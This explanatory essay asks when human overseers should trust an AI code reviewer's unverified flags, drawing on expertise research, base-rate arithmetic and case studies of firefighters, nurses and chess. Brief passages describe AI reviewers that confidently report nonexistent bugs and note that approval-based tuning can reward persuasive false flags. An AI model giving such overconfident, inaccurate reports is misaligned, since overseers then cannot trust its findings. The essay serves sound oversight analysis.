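# When human overseers should trust an AI reviewer's intuitive flags

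## What an intuitive flag is and when intuition deserves trust

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. Language models now do a good deal of this reading, and people also use them to screen vulnerability reports, judge research proposals and monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour. These jobs mostly produce flags. A flag is a reviewer's statement that a particular piece of work contains a flaw, and it often comes before anyone, including the model, has shown that the flaw is real.

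The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service in which several AI agents read each proposed code change, gives this sample finding: "Token refresh races with logout, leaving stale sessions active." A website gives each logged-in user a token, a temporary credential, and replaces it before it expires. If the user logs out during a replacement, the new token may arrive just after the logout has deleted the old one, and the user stays logged in without knowing it. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations finish in an unlucky order.

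Suppose the reviewer has noticed only that the refresh code sits near the logout code, with no visible lock between them, and that this arrangement resembles many past bugs. The code may still be sound, because the lock may be in another file or the server may reject any token whose owner has logged out. A flag raised at this point is an intuitive flag, one based on the work's resemblance to known flaws before any test, proof or step-by-step argument has confirmed it. Settling the matter requires an independent check, a way to find out whether the flag is right without relying on the reviewer's word. Here a programmer could write a test that forces the unlucky order and see whether the session survives. In other cases the check might be a crash or a proof.

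Anthropic has its agents test candidate findings against the code's behaviour before posting them. For customers who want a stricter standard, it suggests requiring a citation of the line in question, "not an inference from naming". An intuitive flag can arise from such an inference when a model infers from a function's familiar name that it does what such functions usually do. A citation doesn't prove that the flag is correct, but it shows a human where to look.

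Speed matters less than the word "intuition" suggests when an overseer is deciding whether to trust a flag. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes a model built for quick judgment, which reads a situation once and returns probabilities with no written reasoning, in about 36 milliseconds for a short request. An Anthropic review takes 20 minutes on average. But a model can write pages of reasoning and still base its final claim on a resemblance to old bugs, and a flag produced in one pass is as good as any other once a failing test backs it. Length may even count against a flag. According to *review prompts*, a set of notes on using an older Claude Sonnet model to review changes to the Linux kernel, "Longer explanations are more likely to be false positives."

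### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Most of this research uses the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who studied the familiar positions that chess masters hold in memory. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon therefore called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue is any observable feature of a situation that a judge uses, knowingly or not, to reach a judgment. A small child telling a dog from a cat and a nurse sensing that an infant is ill are both using recognition, and both may be unable to name the cues they used.

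The definition explains how an intuition can be right but not how often one is, and two schools of psychology disagreed about that for years without really engaging each other. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) brought together a psychologist from each side, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman. Klein had spent much of his career among people such as fire commanders, and he admired how they recognise a situation and act on the first workable plan that comes to mind. Kahneman's views were shaped in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where part of his job was to assess candidates for officer training. After field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do, but statistics from the training school showed that the forecasts were close to worthless. The feeling of insight persisted anyway, and Kahneman named it the illusion of validity.

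A 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl helped Kahneman make sense of this. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl partly blamed the clinicians' errors on their habit of discussing the individual case while forgetting how common the outcome was in general. The same habit matters in the arithmetic of flags, discussed below.

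*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) proposed that one school of researchers had seen experts succeed and the other had seen them fail because they had studied different jobs, which is probably correct. Decision researchers studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers studied people like physicists, whose subject matter is stable. Shanteau found real expertise in occupations including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly despite long experience. A later review, *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), described a clear consensus that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

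### The two conditions

The conditions for trusting an intuition follow almost directly from Simon's definition. If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the judge must have had a chance to learn it.

Kahneman and Klein call the first requirement a high-validity environment, meaning one in which observable cues have stable relationships with outcomes. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it is about to collapse. There is very likely no public sign of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. This is reason enough to trust an experienced fire commander's unease about a floor more than a trader's feeling about a stock, even when we know nothing else about either person. Outcomes can still be uncertain in a high-validity environment. Poker counts as one because a skilled player reliably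 finds the better bets, despite losing many hands.

The second requirement is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which the two psychologists describe as prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Long-range political forecasters don't get such feedback, because outcomes become known years later and are mixed up with everything else that happened.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Robin Hogarth calls a setting where people learn wrong intuitions from such feedback a wicked environment. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He couldn't have learned this from his own experience,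 and more practice would only have made him more confident.

An overseer has to apply these conditions task by task. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, competent at some of their work and poor at the rest. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some tasks of a job and none in others that look similar, and they believe it is typical of professionals. Klein was thinking of experts who do the same task for years and then meet a situation unlike any they have seen, and he counted noticing the difference as part of their skill. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply knowledge from a task they have mastered to one they have not, like the analyst who understands a company well and therefore feels able to say whether its stock is underpriced.

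AI reviewers' skill is patchy in this way too. The kernel notes in *review prompts* rate Claude Sonnet as good at spotting use-after-frees (the program goes on using memory it has already given back), fair at reference counting, bad at array bounds violations and "Really bad at race conditions". These ratings describe an old model, and the weak spots may well have changed since. The flag about token refresh alleges a race condition, so coming from that model it would have deserved much less trust than a use-after-free report written in the same tone. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, lists races among the things the company's own AI reviewers struggle with, because a fault that depends on timing is hard to catch in the static text of a change. It is describing races that reviewers miss, not ones they invent, but both errors would follow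 if the text of a change carries only weak cues to timing.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein reject using a judge's confidence to decide whether to trust their intuition. People have no internal way to distinguish a skilled intuition from one produced by a mental shortcut, since both simply come to mind. Confidence tends to grow with how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can leave a judge very sure.

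A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but it is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT gave the intuitive answer without checking it, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. People also sometimes answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Told that a student read fluently at age four, they guess a grade average about as impressive as the early reading, although early reading only weakly predicts grades. A code reviewer might make the same mistake by judging whether code looks like it has bugs instead of whether it has one.

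The two authors disagree slightly here. Klein's experts seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because they suffer the consequences of their errors, and weather forecasters and engineers often decline to judge matters outside their competence. People in general tend to be overconfident. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions made with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time. Researchers can test whether a language model's stated confidence is better calibrated. A flag's tone is weak evidence of whether it is correct. In *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026), who maintains review guides for parts of the Linux kernel, describes an AI reviewer that finds real bugs but, on hard subsystems, also confidently reports bugs that depend on nonexistent architectural details.

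### Do the conditions apply to machines?

Simon's definition does not mention a brain, so it could also apply to a language model. The 2024 paper *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* suggests that language models correspond roughly to human intuition, because training on an enormous body of text supplies the kind of repeated experience from which people develop intuition.

The first condition carries over without much change, since it concerns the setting rather than who is judging. If nothing in a code change distinguishes a harmful edit from a harmless one, no reader will tell them apart. Where cues exist but are faint, a machine may have the advantage. Kahneman and Klein name two situations in which algorithms clearly beat people. The first is a setting with very high validity, where the task is so predictable that people err mainly through lapses of attention, as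 with the automatic trains at airports. The second is a setting with low validity, where a formula can pick up weak regularities that people overlook and apply them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

Accurate judgment seems to depend heavily on consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic, and he fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only information its clinician also had, but applied it the same way every time.

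It is less clear how much of this advantage a language model shares. Goldberg's formulas took a fixed list of inputs, gave each a fixed weight and returned the same answer for the same case. A language model that reviews code has no such list and can return different findings when run twice on the same change. Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using algorithms, including a reliable, measurable criterion of success and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm out of date. The latter condition may be hard to meet in software, which changes constantly.

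The second condition requires both practice and feedback. Models' one great strength here is practice, because they learn from so many cases. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) draws on 176,616 rounds of code review, each made up of the submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code. Few programmers will read that many reviews in a career. But the feedback is limited, because each round records that somebody commented and somebody acted on the comment, but not whether the comment was right. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the trained system's comments were useful.

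Judgment seems to improve when the judge sees how things turned out. In the last stage of training their model, Ding and colleagues ran candidate actions in executable environments and scored the model's predictions against what happened. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions about such environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. The result fits that idea, but it comes from a company's report on its own product, and the gain is on the sort of task the stage was training.

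Many reviewers learn from approval instead. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment and uses the counts to tune its reviewer. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) build AI judges of news answers and tune them until they agree with labels from human experts. They cite Kahneman and Klein in support, and argue that healthcare diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may all contain tasks that meet the two conditions. Some of these tasks may, but intelligence analysts and court judges are on Shanteau's list of experienced people who perform poorly. A model that has learned to agree with experts can be no better a guide to the truth than their agreement is. The method is a sensible way to copy real skill, but it also copies an illusion of skill where that is what the experts have.

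Approval can also be wicked feedback, because developers do not always notice that a flag is false. A reader commenting on LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, points out that people tend to treat false flags as harmless because they assume the developer will see the mistake and do nothing. But a persuasive false flag can lead a developer to "fix" sound code, perhaps breaking it, and a reviewer that learns from acceptance will then count the episode as a success. The typhoid physician was in a similar position, because his errors looked to him like confirmation.

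### Why not just measure it?

One could object that an overseer need not care about cues and practice if they can count how often the reviewer is right. The psychologists Larrick and Feiler give this objection some support. They want to define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce, because an astrologer can reason about the stars with perfect coherence and still predict nothing.

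Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the reviewer flags. Computing either requires an independent check of which flags were right, which the reviewer also needed in order to learn. When these checks are quick and decisive, a reviewer can become skilled and an overseer can verify that it has, but neither is possible without them.

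In that position, people use a substitute for precision. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), an account of a code review bot, defines precision as the portion of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that programmers at OpenAI respond to the company's AI reviewer with a code change in 52.7% of cases. Both figures measure acceptance, which may be higher or lower than true precision. A developer may accept a needless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct one because a deadline is near. OpenAI's team also ran a more reliable test on bugs that people had already confirmed, but they acknowledge that a list of known bugs cannot show whether a new insight from the reviewer is correct.

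The objection is still partly right. Where a check exists but is impractical to run on every flag, an overseer can run it on a random sample, and will learn more from a hundred checked flags than from any amount of theory about environments. The theory is most useful before that sample exists, and afterwards for judging how widely the result applies. A precision measured on memory bugs may not hold for race conditions. It also may not hold for the same kind of bug in a different body of code, because precision depends arithmetically on how common the bug is.

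### The same reviewer on two piles of work

The base rate is how common flaws are in the material before review. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 changes, catching 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones.

| | 5% of changes flawed | 0.1% of changes flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 500 | 10 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 8 |
| Sound changes | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Flagged wrongly | 950 | 999 |
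| All flags | 1,350 | 1,007 |
| Precision | about 30% | about 0.8% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. What changes is the supply of sound work for it to be wrong about. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, then

precision = *r b* / (*r b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

A flag from this reviewer multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.80/0.10, or eight. Odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, or about a 30% chance of a flaw. Odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999, so the change is still almost certainly fine. For half its flags to be right where only one change in 1,000 is flawed, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only about 0.08% of sound changes instead of 10%. Meehl's clinicians ignored the base rate in the same way when they focused on the vivid details of one patient and neglected how common such patients are.

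The term "false positive rate" makes this worse because it has two meanings. In statistics it is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, which is 10% in both columns. In the software industry it often means the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision and comes to about 70% in the first column and 99% in the second. When *review prompts* gives a "false positive rate" of about 50%, it almost certainly means that half the reports are wrong, since the other reading would have the model flagging half of all sound patches. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure is also one minus precision, but it relies on the engineers' judgment and counts every unmarked finding as correct. An overseer who entered either number in the formula as the statistical false positive rate would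 get a meaningless result.

### When to look and when to block

Flags with low precision can still be worth checking, depending on what is at stake and how much effort checking takes.

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *L* the loss if a real flaw goes through, and *C* the cost of looking. Ignoring the flag costs *p* × *L* on average. Looking costs *C* whether the flag is right or wrong and, provided that the look settles the question and the author repairs any flaw, nothing more. So an overseer should investigate when

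*p* × *L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*L*.

If checking a flag takes an hour of an engineer's time, at $100, and the flaw would cost $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a real flaw is above 10%. A flag from the first pile above is well over that threshold, and one from the second is below it. If the flaw would cost $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and even flags from the second pile are worth checking, though engineers would examine about 126 of them for each real flaw.

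The simple rule doesn't account for the fact that few people would stay attentive through 125 false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues use a fuller version to decide which findings their reviewer should show. They multiply the chance that a finding is right by the loss it would prevent, then subtract both the effort of human verification and the chance that the finding is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. They chose to give up some recall for precision because they think people will bypass a noisy tool. Tabba goes further and holds that a convincing invented bug does more harm than a missed one.

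A flag is often easy to check even when the problem was hard to find. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change to a production service as critical because it would have broken authentication. The failure was easy to miss but obvious once pointed out. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example from chess, in which strong players could see that a champion's idea was sound when led through it, though they would never have found it themselves.

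Blocking a change without looking at it requires more confidence in the flag than looking does. If holding up a sound change costs *D*, blocking blind costs (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, while looking first costs *C*, so blocking blind is better only when *p* > 1 − *C*/*D*. If a needless block costs $2,000 and a look still costs $100, the flag has to be more than 95% likely to be right. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived a similar pair of thresholds for medicine. The physician should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the higher one, and test when it is in between. Their version also allows for tests that err or do harm, which the simple rule here ignores.

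Companies differ on whether an AI reviewer can block a change. Anthropic's never does unless the customer sets it up to. Cloudflare's can, though the company says it is biased toward approval. A change with a single warning goes through, while a critical finding blocks it unless a human forces approval by typing "break glass". Engineers did so on 0.6% of merge requests (Cloudflare's term for proposed changes) in the first month. Cloudflare is proud of that figure, but it is a share of all 48,095 merge requests. The AI reviewers raised only about 7,400 critical findings in that time, so most merge requests were almost certainly never blocked. Engineers may also give in to a wrong block because a small edit is easier than an override.

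Sometimes nobody can check a flag, because no check exists or because it would come too late. The overseer must then either ignore the flag or act on it unverified, and acting is better when *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*). If a needless block again costs $2,000, *p* must exceed 67% when the flaw would cost $1,000, but only about 9% when it would cost $20,000. The decision then depends on *p*, which nobody has been able to measure in these cases.

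## Fire commanders and neonatal nurses

Klein's high opinion of fire commanders goes back to a study he carried out for the US Army in 1985 with Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco. In standard models of decision making, a person lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters and picks the highest total. A commander at a burning house often has less than a minute to decide. The researchers expected commanders to cope by comparing only two options, which they considered a radical hypothesis (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988).

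They interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, for about two hours at a time. The officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end before the interviewers asked anything. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had known at each point, what else he had considered and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They never simply asked why he did something, because that question invites people to speculate about their motives. The 32 accounts they collected contained 156 decision points, where the officer could have taken more than one course of action.

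The officers mostly denied having decided anything. They usually couldn't name any alternatives when asked, and the interviewers had to ask what a foolish novice might have tried. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases. The two-option hypothesis was "too conservative", since one option was usually enough.

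Many of the exceptions came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, where a ruptured tank had produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The local chiefs had plenty of experience with other fires but had never seen one like this. They stumbled around for two days and stopped on the third to plan, and one of them later said that "our heads were like stone." They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and could see immediately what to do.

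### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. An expert recognises a situation, thinks of one fitting action and tests it by imagining how it would play out. The expert recognises the situation by matching it to a prototype, a general pattern learned from many similar incidents. From this match, a commander knows which cues to watch, which goals make sense, what to expect next and what people normally do in such a case.

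At a fire in a plastics factory, for example, the commander saw smoke coming from the front and took it for a simple fire. His goal was to get water onto the seat of the fire, the place where it was burning, and the typical way to do that was to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of the water reaching the seat. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside and changed his plan.

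When the match is good, the commander may act at once. When something about the situation is unusual, he first runs a mental simulation, imagining the action step by step and looking for trouble. If the action works, he carries it out. If it nearly works, he modifies it, and if he can't repair it, he rejects it and considers the next most typical action. He stops when he finds an action that will work, without searching for the best one.

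A rescue from a highway overpass shows the whole process. A semi-conscious woman had jumped and was dangling from a sign's metal support while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew, then imagined fastening the harness from behind and saw that it would strain her back. A second standard device had the same faults, and he couldn't think of an adaptation simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally, less than a minute after he began considering options, he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which have one buckle and can go on from behind.

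The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but had not thought of it at the time.

In this model, recognition only proposes an action, and people normally test it before acting. An overseer who receives an intuitive flag should also treat it as a proposal and ask whether and how it has been tested. The overpass case also shows the limits of a mental test. The commander's test ruled out the harness, but it had the same gap as his first idea because he was picturing a belt on a firefighter. An AI reviewer that reasons through how a logout might collide with a token refresh has run a similar test, which is better than relying on resemblance alone but is not an independent check.

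### A fire that was too hot and too quiet

At three of the decision points, the commander was alerted when events stopped fitting the pattern he had recognised. In the best known of these, a captain led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on flames towards the back. The flames kept returning, and the room stayed intensely hot when the water should have cooled it. It was also strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was happening, but he ordered his men out, and shortly afterwards part of the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below them.

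The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues' plainer explanation is that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and in this house they did not. That mismatch was a cue that his picture of the fire was wrong, but it didn't show what the right one was, so his warning was correct even though he couldn't have named the danger.

He also acted without testing the warning, which was sensible. Pulling a crew out for a few minutes does little harm compared with losing them, so even a modest chance of danger justified the order. A vague warning would be a much weaker reason to abandon a building with people trapped inside.

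### Nurses who could not say how they knew

An infection can quickly become life-threatening for a newborn in intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could detect these infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein recount that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it.

The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interviews for identifying the cues and strategies skilled people use. The fireground interviews were an early example. Because people often explain their own judgments inaccurately, the interviewer asks about particular incidents in detail and infers the cues from what the expert noticed at each stage. The interviews with nurses revealed various cues, including some that nursing and medical publications had not yet described. Several were the opposite of the signs doctors look for in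 an infected adult.

Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme on the early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The programme spread widely among nurses. Agreement between nurses at two hospitals makes it less likely that the cues were mistaken beliefs shared within one ward, but comparing the cues with every baby's test results would provide stronger evidence.

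A follow-up on another disease shows in more detail what such interviews recover. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel. It affects 1% to 7.7% of babies admitted to intensive care and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. The early signs include a growing girth and traces of blood in the stool, but most babies on the ward are likely to show some of them at some point, often just because their digestion is immature. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

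The experienced nurses judged each sign against the particular baby and searched the chart for an innocent explanation. They also knew what should come next if the disease was real. One or two early bowel signs made them suspicious enough to look for more. When two or more bowel signs appeared together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or senior nurse so that feeding could stop. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard abdomen, they called the doctor immediately.

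The sepsis nurses' inability to explain their judgments was no evidence that they were wrong. They had knowledge that took trained interviewers and detailed cases to put into words. Klein (2015) argues in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* that expertise consists mainly of such tacit knowledge, which people find hard to articulate and often can't bring to mind. Firefighters, for instance, have to walk on both spongy and solid roofs to learn what a dangerously spongy one feels like, because no description can replace that experience.

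An overseer who dismisses every flag that lacks a good explanation will therefore lose some correct ones. Checking explanations against the textbook can also lead to errors, since a doctor who knew only the adult signs of infection would have marked some of the nurses' cues as mistakes. But a reviewer's inability to explain a flag is no reason to trust it more. Asking what exactly the reviewer noticed, and what else should be visible if the flaw is real, is probably more useful than asking why it believes the flag, because the overseer can check the answers.

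### Remembered successes and missing false alarms

The main criticism of this research is that it starts from people's memories, and people remember the hunches that came true. A nurse who worried about every baby on the ward would also have a true story about catching an infection before the laboratory did. To work out her precision, a researcher would need to count the babies she worried about who stayed well. The fireground study has no such count, and Klein and colleagues say they were studying how commanders decide, not whether the decisions were correct.

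Doherty complained in 1993 that naturalistic decision making, the school of research Klein belongs to, is "simply silent on what constitutes an error". Doherty later asked whether its researchers could detect an error as it happened, without hindsight. Lipshitz, in *Naturalistic decision making perspectives on decision errors*, rejects the blanket charge but accepts that the questions deserve serious attention.

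Memory also changes the stories. The captain was describing a fire from ten years earlier, and the fireground report contains two versions. In one, the floor collapses within a minute of the crew's escape. In the other, the captain is still inside, asking about a man he believes is missing, and jumps out of a window when the floor of the next room gives way. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* repeats the neater version, with everyone already outside. The heat and the quiet appear in all three accounts, so the cues may well be accurate, but the story is poor evidence of how narrowly the crew escaped.

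Klein and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model, and they had not formally checked whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. But their method was biased against their central finding, because the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and chose difficult incidents, where officers had the most reason to compare options.

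Commanders report that they seldom deliberate, and the best evidence that these reports are not just errors of memory comes from video of real incidents. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 British commanders and recorded 33 incidents, from storm damage to a coach crash with more than 60 casualties. They coded each commander's activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Official guidance put the three in that order. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first move after assessing the situation was to act, with no planning in between. The pattern was much the same whether or not time was short.

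The recordings give less support to the model's second step, mental simulation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little sign that commanders anticipated the consequences of their actions. A camera could miss a few seconds of silent imagining, but the commanders also watched their footage within 24 hours and talked through their thinking. Mental simulation may be rarer in practice than the interviews suggest.

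Cohen-Hatton and Honey later studied training in "decision controls", which FireRescue1 describes as a rapid mental checklist. Once a possible action has come to mind, commanders use it to consider their goals, the likely consequences and the balance of risk and benefit. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*, brief training markedly affected how commanders made decisions, and national guidance for British fire services now describes the process. If experienced commanders benefit from being taught to test their first idea, an overseer shouldn't assume that an AI reviewer has tested its own first idea.

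The lack of false alarms in the evidence is a harder problem. The camera study doesn't help, because the researchers did not assess whether the decisions were good. Militello partly addressed the problem by asking each nurse to describe a correct hunch, a wrong one, and a case in which the nurse missed the disease or mistook it for something else. The evidence therefore includes errors, but an example of each kind doesn't show how common each kind is. Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the highly experienced nurses and those with one to three years in intensive care. Two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies, or the interviews may not capture what makes the best nurses better.

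To measure the nurses' precision, somebody would have to record every suspicion when it arose, including those about babies who turned out to be healthy, and compare the record with the test results. This should be easier with an AI reviewer, which can log every flag immediately.

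## Chess masters and game-playing networks

Chess players keep the kind of record that the hospital wards lacked. They write down every move of a serious game, nobody disputes the result, and ratings calculated from wins and losses measure each player's strength. Researchers can therefore compare experts with weaker players without relying on anyone's memory of past successes. Kahneman and Klein trace Klein's school of research back to early studies of chess masters.

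In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But masters quickly found good moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones and often never considered the best move. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. Like the fire commanders, the masters still tested a move in their heads before playing it.

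### Five seconds at the board

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did so almost perfectly, and weaker players did much worse. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They took positions from about the 21st move of published games, when 24 to 26 pieces remained. After viewing a position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

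Chase and Simon then placed the pieces on the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's memory for the pieces themselves was evidently no better than anyone else's.

People can hold only a handful of items in mind for a few seconds. Someone with room for about five items can remember 20 or more pieces if each item contains four or five, so Chase and Simon reasoned that chess masters must store several pieces as one item. They called such an item a chunk, a familiar configuration stored in memory and recognised as one unit.

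The researchers videotaped the players and timed the pauses between placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to stand side by side, defend one another or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than expected by chance. The groupings were similar when players copied a position in plain view, placing a few pieces after each glance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stock types: chains of pawns, the usual formations around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

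One prediction was that, if everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, the master would recall larger chunks than the other two players but no more of them. The master's first chunks were larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the others' 2.6 and 2.4. Contrary to the prediction, the master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position, while the others recalled between five and six.

Chase and Simon concluded that years of practice turn slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception, so that a master "sees" the right move. A recall test with one master can't establish this by itself, because remembering a position is a different task from finding a good move in it. The conclusion also depends on de Groot's finding that masters are better at choosing which moves to consider.

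### Later corrections

Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. The lower figure came from a computer simulation of the recall test, and at least one critic thought it too high. Later experiments gave the figure some support by showing that players recall mirrored positions less well, which suggests that they store each pattern together with its place on the board and therefore need a great many patterns.

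Stronger chess players do recall scrambled boards better than weaker players, but only slightly. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that used random positions, and the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, in which the master recalled slightly fewer pieces than the beginner. A player rated 400 points above another, enough to score about 91% against them, recalls about five more pieces from a real position and about one more from a random position. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small effect reliably.

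On a random board, a chess master loses most of the usual advantage in recall but keeps a little. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that someone who knows many patterns will occasionally find one that arose by chance. Their computer simulation, which learned chunks from real games, also recalled more of a random board as it learned more chunks.

The account of chunks also needed revision. When Gobet and Simon repeated the 1973 study in *Expert Chess Memory*, they confirmed the two-second boundary but found that their masters used much larger chunks. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* lists other problems with the original model. Masters can remember several boards, and a distracting task disturbs their recall only slightly, which suggests that they don't hold the position only in short-term memory. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates, large structures in long-term memory that represent a familiar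 type of position, with slots for details that vary. *Expert Memory*, a comparison of four theories, found that chunking was consistent with most of the evidence and that template theory fit best, though one of template theory's inventors made the comparison.

Skill is also linked to memory for meaningful material outside chess. Gobet and Simon cite studies of Go, bridge, electronics and computer programs. An experienced programmer therefore probably recognises familiar patterns in code too, and may struggle somewhat when the code contains few of them.

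### A network that plays without looking ahead

Chess meets both conditions for skilled intuition almost perfectly. The rules never change and both players can see the whole board, so a formation that is weak in one game will be weak for the same reasons in the next. Players learn the result within hours and can review the moves afterwards. The feedback is imperfect only because players can't tell from a loss alone which of 40 moves caused it.

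Researchers can remove even that imperfection when they train a machine. Strong chess programs normally search by examining possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used one of these programs, Stockfish 16, to teach a neural network to play without searching. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion evaluated moves, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years.

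Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts the score into a chance of winning, so a one-pawn lead means a chance of about 59%. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin for each move. To play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

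In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised the answers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes another network that can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down, and find the only move that saves the game.

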